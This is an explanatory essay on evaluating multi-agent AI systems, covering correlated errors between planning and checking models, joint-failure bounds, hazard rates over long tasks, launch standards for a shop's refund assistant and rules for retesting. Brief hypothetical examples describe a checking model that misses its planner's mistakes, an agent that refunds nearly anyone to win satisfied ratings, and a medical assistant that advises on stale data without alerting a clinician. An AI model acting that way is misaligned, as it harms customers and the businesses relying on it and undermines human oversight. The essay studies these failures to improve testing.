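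Models often agree on wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 160 of which every model answered incorrectly. Each of those 160 questions had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

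*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in two much larger collections, one of 349 models and one of 71. Related models agreed especially often when both were wrong, but so did some models with no known connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. Upgrading both the planning model and the checking model may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while increasing the share that the checker misses.

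*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can affect a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors. However, weaker models can outvote the best one even when their errors are unrelated, which may explain part of the gap.

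These studies mostly measure whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That matters when models vote, because the correct answer can win if the wrong answers differ. For a checking model, how often it errs on cases the planning model got wrong matters more.

### An experiment with pairs of agents

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured this kind of joint failure in pairs of agents, varying how much the two had in common. They generated 18,000 small tasks, which they call missions, such as applying a refund policy, adding up an order or checking a transaction limit. One agent worked on each mission and handed its output to the other. A program, rather than a language model, checked whether each agent had met every strict requirement of its contract.

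The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, on a smaller model from the same company or on a model from Google, with 6,000 missions for each:

| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 131 |
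| Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 107 |

With two copies of the same model, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those, or 90.0%.

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It equals 1 if the failures are independent. It was much lower when the second agent ran on a different model from the first, both in the main experiment and in two other arrangements of agents. Using a different company's model did not lower it significantly further in the main experiment, where the 95% interval for the additional drop in the logarithm of the odds ratio ran from −0.09 to 0.55. One of the other arrangements showed a small additional drop.

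Using a different model helped less than the odds ratios suggest. With Gemma as the second agent, both agents failed in 33.1% of missions, compared with 36.3% for two copies of Mistral and the 14.0% expected if the agents failed independently. Some kinds of mission were probably hard for all three models.

A simpler measure, the share of missions with at least one failure in which both agents failed, ranks the models misleadingly. It was 79.4% with Gemma and 73.6% with Ministral, which would make staying with the same company look better. But Ministral is a weaker model and failed alone in 757 missions, which lowered the share without making Ministral any better at avoiding the first agent's failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues had chosen another measure before the experiment and switched to the odds ratio after seeing this reversal. They disclose the change and report all their measures.

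When one agent hands work to another, the second may also fail simply because it receives bad input. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore examined agents that worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Pairs running on the same model still had odds ratios of roughly 140 to 200, so bad input cannot explain the whole effect. One such pair kept the same model while the experimenters changed a third agent's model. The pair's results did not change significantly, as expected if the change of model caused the differences elsewhere.

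The main experiment also shows dependence helping a series design. Two copies of Mistral both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, whereas the product rule gives 38.1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this point in general, although they emphasise the danger of overestimating reliability in their abstract. That warning applies when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

The paper is a preprint, and it tested small models on generated missions. Its agents also failed more than a third of the time, far more often than a shop would accept. In a smaller test, Grok 4.5 worked first and handed its output to Mistral. Grok failed in only 33 of 1,901 missions, but Mistral failed in all 33 of those. If their failures were independent, both would have failed in about two missions. This suggests that dependence can persist at low failure rates, but bad input from Grok could explain all of the dependence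 in this test.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues of three agents that classify cases from network security and hospital readmissions. Joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently. The agents were conventional statistical classifiers, so the study supports the general point about joint errors but does not replicate the comparison between language models.

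### A guaranteed minimum from joint measurements

An evaluator can measure how often small groups of components succeed together, which is a middle ground between assuming that components fail independently and assuming nothing about how their failures are related. Bhardwaj and colleagues use these measurements to calculate the lowest success rate the whole system could have.

They applied the method to 717 missions that four copies of the same model had each attempted. Every mission gives one of 16 patterns of success and failure. For example, 1101 means that only the third agent failed. If x_c is the unknown share of missions with pattern c, the calculation finds the smallest value of

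x_1111,

subject to x_c ≥ 0, Σ x_c = 1 and, for every measured group S,

l_S ≤ (total share of patterns in which all of S succeed) ≤ u_S.

The limits l_S and u_S are the ends of a confidence interval for how often that group succeeds together. The intervals are wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence. Because every condition is a sum of unknown shares, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly when there are only a few components. The number of patterns doubles with each added component, so the method becomes impractical for large systems.

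The guaranteed minimum probability that all four agents succeed was 24.55% when calculated from the four individual success rates and the six rates for pairs. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised it to 41.16%. All four agents succeeded in 53.3% of the missions, so even the higher minimum is cautious. Most of the remaining gap comes from the small number of missions. If the 14 measured rates were exact, they would place the probability between 52.7% and 53.4%.

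An evaluator with these results would not need the linear program, because all four agents attempted the same missions. Counting the missions where all four succeeded gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 50%, which is better than 41%. The linear program is useful when nobody has run the full combination but there are records of smaller groups working on the same cases. For example, a team that wants to combine four existing components could use past tests of two or three of them together.

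### How a fitted model can mislead

Another approach is to fit a statistical model of the dependence between failures. A common model in reliability work assumes that one hidden, normally distributed factor makes all the components more or less likely to fail. The model gives a single estimate instead of a wide range, but the estimate may be wrong in a way that cannot be detected from the data.

Suppose three components each succeed 60% of the time and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. For any such system,

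P(all succeed) ≥ P(1 and 2) + P(1 and 3) − P(1) = 46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33.0%.

The true value could be anywhere from 33.0% to 46.5%. The hidden-factor model gives 39.2%, but a system with a true rate of 33.0% would produce the same individual and pairwise figures.

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated both systems 200 times at each of four sample sizes. Each time, they fitted the model and calculated a lower confidence bound, which should be at or below the true success rate 95% of the time:

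| Missions | Bound was valid when the model was right | Bound was valid when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

More data makes the bound less reliable when the model is wrong. With a small sample, the margin of error is wide enough that the bound sometimes falls below the true 33.0%. As the sample grows, the margin shrinks and the bound moves closer to 39.2%. The linear program's minimum was valid in every simulation.

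The simulated system was a deliberate worst case, and a real system might be much closer to the model. But individual and pairwise success rates aren't enough to tell whether it is, so the evaluator needs some cases in which all the components ran together.

### Estimating wrong refunds

For the refund assistant, the general form of the product rule gives an estimate without assuming independence:

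P(wrong refund paid) = P(planner proposes it) × P(checker approves | planner proposes it).

The second factor, the share of wrong proposals that the checking model approves, has to be measured on the planning model's own mistakes. Suppose the planning model proposes a wrong refund in 8% of ineligible requests. The evaluator writes a set of wrong proposals to test the checking model, which approves 5% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that the system issues wrong refunds in 0.4% of ineligible requests. The evaluator then collects 100 wrong proposals that the planning model actually made, and the checking model approves 30. The estimate rises to 2.4%, six times as high. The written proposals probably contained obvious mistakes, while the planning model's real mistakes were harder for the checking model to detect because the two models are similar.

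At a rate of 8%, collecting 100 wrong proposals takes about 1,250 trials. The evaluator could count the wrong refunds directly in those trials, so the first estimate takes no fewer trials this way. Later estimates do, because the shop can test every new checking model on the same 100 proposals. The shop should also test each new checker on a set of correct proposals, since a checker that rejects everything would stop every wrong refund but also deny refunds to eligible customers. If the shop replaces the planning model, it needs to collect a new set of wrong proposals.

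### Errors that make later errors more likely

Dependence between the steps of a single run also matters. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

Toby Ord applied a similar model to measurements by METR in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and an agent's 50% horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord proposed that the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of the task given success so far, stays constant. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

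S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive substance, the agent has a half-life. The model implies that its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Models received a list of words, each paired with a number, then were given one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. They had all the information they needed and no planning to do. Most models almost always got the first step right, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

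The conversation gets longer with every turn, which could explain the decline. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models performed better with long histories but were still more likely to make mistakes when the history contained their own earlier ones.

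Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a newer reasoning model will show it. The task was artificial, and a shop's assistant gets many more kinds of information during a run.

If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success depends only on how accurate the model is after a history with no mistakes, because any run with a mistake has already failed. Earlier errors matter when an agent can recover. In the refund assistant, the checking model may reject a wrong proposal, and the planning model then tries again with its own mistake still in the conversation. If that mistake makes another more likely, treating the second attempt as independent of the first overestimates how often the assistant recovers.

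A single error rate per step can also hide differences between kinds of step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured errors separately for three jobs in long runs, which were recognising a record the model had already seen, processing the current record and keeping a count. Errors in recognising duplicates rose as the runs got longer, while processing stayed roughly stable and the count had no errors. But when the experimenter inserted irrelevant text before each step, the count failed in every run. The refund assistant may therefore get worse at recognising that a customer has already received a refund as a conversation gets longer, even if it reads each new message as well as before.

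### What success on longer tasks can tell us

Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were mostly around 0.6.

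This greatly changes the predicted horizons at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds, while k = 0.6 gives about 3 seconds. Another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that such horizons are very uncertain. Someone who needs 99% reliability should measure it on tasks of the relevant length instead of calculating it from a 50% horizon.

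A more recent objection is that a curve across many tasks cannot show how the hazard changes within a single task. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 10 minutes for an agent, and half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The hazard is constant in every task. The average success rate falls by 28% as task length increases from zero to 10 minutes, but by only 8% from 60 to 70 minutes, because most of the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the agent's hazard falls as it works on a task.

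Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects the curves in general and uses repeated runs to avoid it. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a 10-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 20-minute task does, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. Two successes should be less common if the hazard falls during a task and more common if it rises.

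When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the intervals pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising hazard, and none of ten models did in a separate analysis of only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

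This is a single-author preprint, and its method relies on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data. A task that takes a human twice as long might be more than twice as hard for an agent, which would look like a rising hazard even if the agent never became more likely to fail as a run went on. An evaluator needs to test the same task at several lengths to tell greater difficulty from a rising hazard.

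The shop can do this with long refund conversations by saving the assistant's state at several points and measuring how often it gets the next five steps right. At each point, some copies have a history without mistakes and others include a wrong proposal that the checking model rejected. If the assistant gets all five steps right in 90 of 100 copies without mistakes but only 70 of 100 with a rejected proposal, the shop could remove rejected proposals from the conversation before the planning model tries again. Removing earlier turns reduced the effect of past mistakes in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. The shop would still have to keep the checking model's reason for the rejection, or the planning model might make the same proposal again.

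## Judging fitness for the intended use

After testing, someone at the shop has to decide whether customers should use the refund assistant. The evaluator has a result for each slice, but customers' requests fall into some slices far more often than others, some failures do far more harm, and some requests fit no slice.

### An average and a set of minimum standards

The expected success rate across the tested slices is

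R = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the share of conversations in slice i and r_i is the success rate on that slice. An average can hide a weak slice just as it can hide a broken component, so the shop should also set a limit on each slice's failure rate before the tests begin.

Suppose the evaluator runs 300 independent trials per slice, each on a different case. A slice meets its standard if the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is below the limit, and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise the result is unresolved. With invented figures:

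| Slice | Share of conversations | Failures in 300 trials | Success rate | Limit on failures | Bound on failure rate | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 53% | 6 | 98% | 5% | At most 3.9% | Met |
| Eligible refund | 23% | 15 | 95% | 10% | At most 7.6% | Met |
| Address change | 14% | 9 | 97% | 1% | At least 1.6% | Failed |
| Ineligible refund | 6% | 24 | 92% | 10% | At most 11.1% | Unresolved |
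| Everything else | 4% | No trials | Unknown | None set | None | Untested |

Address changes are the only slice that clearly fails its standard, even though they have the second-highest success rate in the table and the weighted average of 96.8% looks good enough to launch. In all nine failed address changes, the assistant would have sent a parcel to the wrong home. With 1,500 address changes a month, about 45 parcels would go to the wrong home each month.

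The average leaves out the last row, so the success rate over all conversations could range from 92.9%, if the assistant fails every untested request, to 96.9%, if it handles them all correctly.

A weighted average lets good results on one slice make up for bad results on another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), a paper on combining evidence from separate AI evaluations, calls this "compensability" and argues that it is unacceptable where a use has a red line. For example, better answers about order status don't make up for sending a customer's parcel to a stranger.

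The shop could instead put a price on each failure. At $2 for a wrong order status and $60 for a lost parcel, 1,000 conversations would cost about $21 in status errors and $252 in lost parcels, which would make the problem obvious. This works for losses the shop can refund, but less well for giving a stranger a customer's name and purchases, because any price for that is a guess and the decision may depend on it.

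Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set limits when no general standard exists. The first is to compare the system with an earlier version, a similar system or people doing the same job. If the shop's staff send 1% of parcels to the wrong address, 1% is a reasonable limit for the assistant. The second is to list failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, then fix and retest the system until they stop. The retests should include new cases, or the team may only be fixing the ones it has already seen.

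The shop could now remove the address command, pass those requests to staff and launch the rest. It can't do the same with ineligible refunds, because a customer's eligibility becomes clear only during the conversation. Launching eligible refunds means launching ineligible ones too, so the unresolved result delays both. If the true failure rate is 8%, a new test would need about 1,300 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10%.

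### Two sound results that do not join up

The decision to launch also relies on evidence from outside the slices, such as a developer's benchmark scores or a study of how well staff check the assistant's work. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences do not automatically support the inference that joins them:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, such as "this benchmark score predicts good drafts" and "good drafts lead to good final work". C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference, from the score to the final work. Warr(C) means the evidence for C is strong enough for the intended use.

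His example is a law firm in Ontario that is considering an assistant for legal research. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model, and the firm wants to know whether lawyers can rely on the assistant's memos after review. Reynolds's interface audit compares the two ends of the join in five fields:

| Field | What the developer tested | What the firm would use |
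|---|---|---|
| Object | The language model alone | The model with a legal database, prompts, a citation checker and review by a lawyer |
| Population | Questions written to the benchmark's rules | The firm's own requests about termination clauses and notice periods |
| Conditions | All materials supplied with the question | A live search of the firm's database |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Defects left in the memo after review |
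| Period | The date of the benchmark | The next six months |

The word "legal" applies to both columns, but none of the fields match. Each mismatch shows what further evidence the firm would need. For example, because the objects differ, the firm would need to test the complete assistant.

When all five fields match, auditors also check whether the assumptions behind one result still hold for the other, and whether the evaluators propagated the uncertainty, accounting for any dependence between the studies. Two studies that share test items or use related models provide less evidence than two unrelated ones.

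Legal research tools are a real example of this kind of gap. Companies had advertised them as free of invented citations because they searched trusted databases. The databases may well have been reliable, but nobody had shown that the tools' answers were. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to tools from two of the largest providers.

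### The law firm's own test

In Reynolds's example, the firm tests the complete assistant on 200 past requests of each type. Before they see any output, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The assistant then writes one memo from its normal search results and another after the testers add similar but irrelevant cases near the top of those results. A memo is defective if it cites a source that doesn't exist, cites a passage that doesn't support its claim, or omits a required authority.

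The firm accepts a use only if the upper 95% bound on defects after review is below 3% and no memo contains a citation that doesn't exist. Reynolds made up the results to show how the audit works:

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Bound on defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
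| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

The firm can use the assistant for termination clauses, with review, as long as the version stays the same, because the firm has no evidence about later versions. With normal search results, review reduced the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses but only 65% for notice periods, so a single figure for how well lawyers catch mistakes would have misled the firm about both.

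The good result on termination clauses does not confirm the developer's benchmark. The firm tested only one assistant, and a single benchmark score can't show whether higher scores go with fewer defects. To find out, the firm would need to test several systems on the same requests. Reynolds calls the firm's study a "replacement" for the benchmark evidence because it would support the same decision even if the benchmark had never existed.

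### Handing a refund to staff

The refund assistant has a similar join where it passes refunds above $500 to staff. Suppose it hands over 98% of these requests correctly in tests, and a review found that staff decided 97% of last year's refunds correctly. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 95% of large refunds will be handled correctly.

The audit shows a mismatch in every field. Last year, staff read the customer's own emails, but now they read a summary by the planning model. The review covered refunds of all sizes, most of them small. Staff could take a day to reply, whereas the customer now waits in the chat. The review assumed that staff had all the facts, but the assistant passes its test when the request reaches the staff queue, even if the summary leaves something out. The review also took place before the shop introduced its 90-day limit for damaged goods.

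The shop could fix all of this with a new study in which staff decide large refunds from the assistant's summaries under current conditions. Suppose 10% of the summaries contain an error and staff catch 82% of the errors, so 1.8% of requests end with an uncaught error. The shop then tests a new planning model that makes errors in 5% of its summaries. If staff still caught 82% of them, the rate of uncaught errors would fall to 0.9%.

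But the two models may make different kinds of errors:

| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors that are wrong facts (staff catch 95%) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of errors that are missing facts (staff catch 30%) | 20% | 80% |
| Errors that staff catch | 82% | 43% |
| Requests with an uncaught error | 1.8% | 2.9% |

Staff can check a wrong fact against the order record, but they rarely notice when something is missing. The new model makes half as many errors, yet the staff miss more of them.

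Reynolds gives a formula for joins like this. If B is the result of the first study, D is the intermediate outcome and Z is the final one, then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) P(D = d | B).

Here, B is the error rate of a particular planning model, D is whether a summary has an error, and Z is whether an error remains after staff have decided. If a study of staff ignores which model wrote each summary, it estimates P(Z | D). That estimate can't stand in for P(Z | D, B) here, because how likely staff are to catch an error depends on which model wrote the summary.

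The shop can avoid the join by following several hundred large refund requests from the customer's first message to the staff's decision. It would have to repeat the study for each new planning model, but it wouldn't need to know in advance what kinds of errors the model makes.

### Whether the audit adds anything new

One objection is that researchers in educational testing solved this problem long ago. In argument-based validity, which Michael Kane set out in detail in 2013, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not of the test itself. Whoever proposes an interpretation or use has to state and support every assumption between the score and the decision. A complete argument would already include the assumption that the two ends of a join match.

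Reynolds agrees and says he has not found a gap in Kane's theory. He replies that Kane's rule that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link assumes the links form a chain. In AI, a developer publishes one study, a customer runs another, and somebody puts them together later. Neither study was designed to show whether the results connect, and the audit gives people a routine way to ask.

That makes the audit a checklist for applying an existing theory, which is useful if it helps people find gaps they would otherwise miss. Nobody has tested whether it does yet, but Reynolds suggests comparing evaluators' decisions with and without the audit. Filling in the five fields is mostly clerical, but finding the problem with missing facts would take someone who knows how staff check refunds. An evaluator can also make any claim pass by narrowing it enough, so the shop should write down its claims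 before seeing the results.

### Evidence about whole runs

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that developers need evidence about complete trajectories under realistic conditions as well as component tests. In one of their invented examples, a medical AI assistant retrieves a well-formed laboratory result and writes a fluent message, so the separate parts can pass their tests. But the result is 105 minutes old, and the hospital's limit for medication decisions is 60 minutes. The assistant gives advice anyway, without alerting a clinician.

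To see what researchers have studied, Mirto and colleagues sorted 262 papers on validating agentic systems by their main concern:

| Main concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on tasks | 105 | 40.1% |
| Safety | 61 | 23.3% |
| Interaction between agents | 47 | 17.9% |
| Regulation and audit | 35 | 13.4% |
| Whether results stay valid over time | 14 | 5.3% |

Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed a benchmark or another scored evaluation. A shop has far less guidance on how long its test results will stay valid.

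The study counts papers without grading them, so its counts don't show whether the methods for checking validity over time are weak or whether benchmarks are good evidence. It also counts each paper under only one concern, so a benchmark paper that also examines change over time would not appear among the 14. One person selected the papers. A second person who classified them independently agreed on 226 of the 262.

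The share of papers on validity over time is low partly because other topics grew. These papers made up 7 of the 53 published before 2025 (13%) and 7 of the 209 published since (3%), while benchmarks for language-model agents multiplied. None of these counts can establish the claim about trajectories. Experiments in which improving one component made the whole system worse support it better.

### What a slice catalogue leaves out

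A slice catalogue covers complete trajectories but can still miss things that matter to the shop. Singapore AISI would add several practical measures. An assistant might pass every slice and still be too slow or too expensive to use, so the evaluator should measure response time and the cost of each successful task. The test conversations should include malicious users and different kinds of customers. The evaluator should give partial credit for completed stages so the team can see how far a failed run got. People who know the field should check the test cases and the grading.

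*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues that evaluation needs a different kind of evidence because two agents can get the same score by different strategies, and the strategy often determines what happens when conditions change. In one of its examples, which is similar to the refund assistant, two customer-service agents both get "satisfied" ratings. One asks about the problem and works out a solution, while the other immediately offers a full refund, which may encourage people to make false complaints.

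In the notation of Cherep and colleagues, M is the score, π_A and π_B are the two agents' policies for choosing actions, and φ is the property the evaluator cares about. If

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is an additional measurement that differs when φ differs. For the customer-service agents, they suggest making the complaints more or less complicated and counting the turns in each conversation. An agent that behaves the same way whatever the complaint is probably following a script.

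Testing on the refund assistant's slices would reveal an agent that refunds everyone, but it might not reveal one that ignores photographs. Suppose two versions of the assistant each approve 95% of eligible refunds for damaged items, and every test customer sends a clear photograph of the damage. The evaluator then reruns the cases with a photograph of an undamaged item, and one version approves 4% of them while the other approves 90%. The second version would refund almost anyone who claimed that an item was broken, yet it scored the same as the first on the original slice.

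A reasonable objection to treating behavioural tests separately is that once the evaluator has thought of the undamaged photograph, it can become a test case with its own success condition. Cherep and colleagues answer a similar point by arguing that nobody can add a property to the score before identifying it, and that behavioural tests are a way to find such properties. Theirs is a position paper and its customer-service agents are invented, but it also describes experiments in which they changed prices, ratings and other details in an online shop. Leading agents were far more sensitive to these changes than human shoppers were.

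Singapore AISI's guidance is easier to apply before a launch because most of it lists things to measure and conditions to reproduce. The behavioural tests take more work because someone has to decide what to vary. For the shop, a sensible start is to vary details that should not affect a decision, such as a threat to leave a bad review, and details that should, such as the photograph.

### When a result expires

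A slice result describes one version of the system, used by one group of people over one period. Mirto and colleagues argue that evaluators should specify in advance which changes invalidate a result and what to retest when they happen. Otherwise, a team can see its monitoring figures drift without knowing when its old results are no longer valid.

According to Reynolds, a change reopens only the claims whose system, conditions or assumptions it affects. The definitions of the slices, the test cases and the grading rules can usually stay. For the refund assistant, the rules could look like this:

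| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model for planning or checking | Every slice, and the measurement of how often both models fail together |
| New prompt for the planning model | Every slice, starting with those where failures do the most harm |
| New or altered tool | Slices that use the tool or could use it, and a small sample of the others |
| New memory policy | Slices that read customer notes, in the sequences where one conversation could affect the next |
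| New group of users | No slice at first: update the weights, then check whether the test cases still resemble real requests |

The evaluator can use the table of what each slice reads and writes, along with the recorded trajectories, to work out which slices a change affects. The sample from the other slices is a check on that table, because an agent may start using a new tool where nobody expected it. This sample will catch only large problems, since fifty trials without a failure still leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. A slice with a 1% limit therefore needs a full rerun whenever the change could plausibly affect it.

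If only the share of conversations in each slice changes, the evaluator can recalculate the average from the existing results. Suppose that after Christmas, order status falls to 35% of conversations and address changes to 8%, while eligible refunds rise to 35% and ineligible ones to 18%. If the success rate on each slice stays the same, the average falls from 96.8% to 95.7%. The number of failed ineligible requests per 1,000 conversations triples, from about 5 to about 14, which may matter more to the shop than the drop in the average. If the new customers also write differently or return different products, the old success rates may no longer apply and the evaluator needs new test cases.

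Some changes come from outside the shop. A provider might update a model under the same name, or a courier might change what its tracking service returns. The shop can ask the provider for a fixed version and for notice of changes. Reynolds argues that if a provider offers neither a fixed version nor enough information to tell what changed, its customer should approve a narrower or conditional use. Running a fixed set of cases every week would help detect unannounced changes. Singapore AISI likewise recommends reusing the pre-launch tests for monitoring, with rules for when to reassess the system. Monitoring can't replace testing before launch, because the shop's customers would then discover the failures.

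### Intended purpose in EU law

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses the term "intended purpose" for a system's declared use. It defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Because this includes advertising, if a company sells the refund assistant as able to "handle any customer request", its intended purpose may be much wider than the four slices in its tests.

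In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's strictest duties, which apply to high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A shop's refund assistant probably falls in neither group. However, since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

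For high-risk systems, a record of changes will be useful legally as well as technically. Legal 500 explains that a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. A provider that has recorded each new model, prompt and tool, along with the slices it reran, can more easily show what changed and when. The same record can list the tested uses beside the advertised ones, so that anyone can see which advertised uses the provider hasn't tested.
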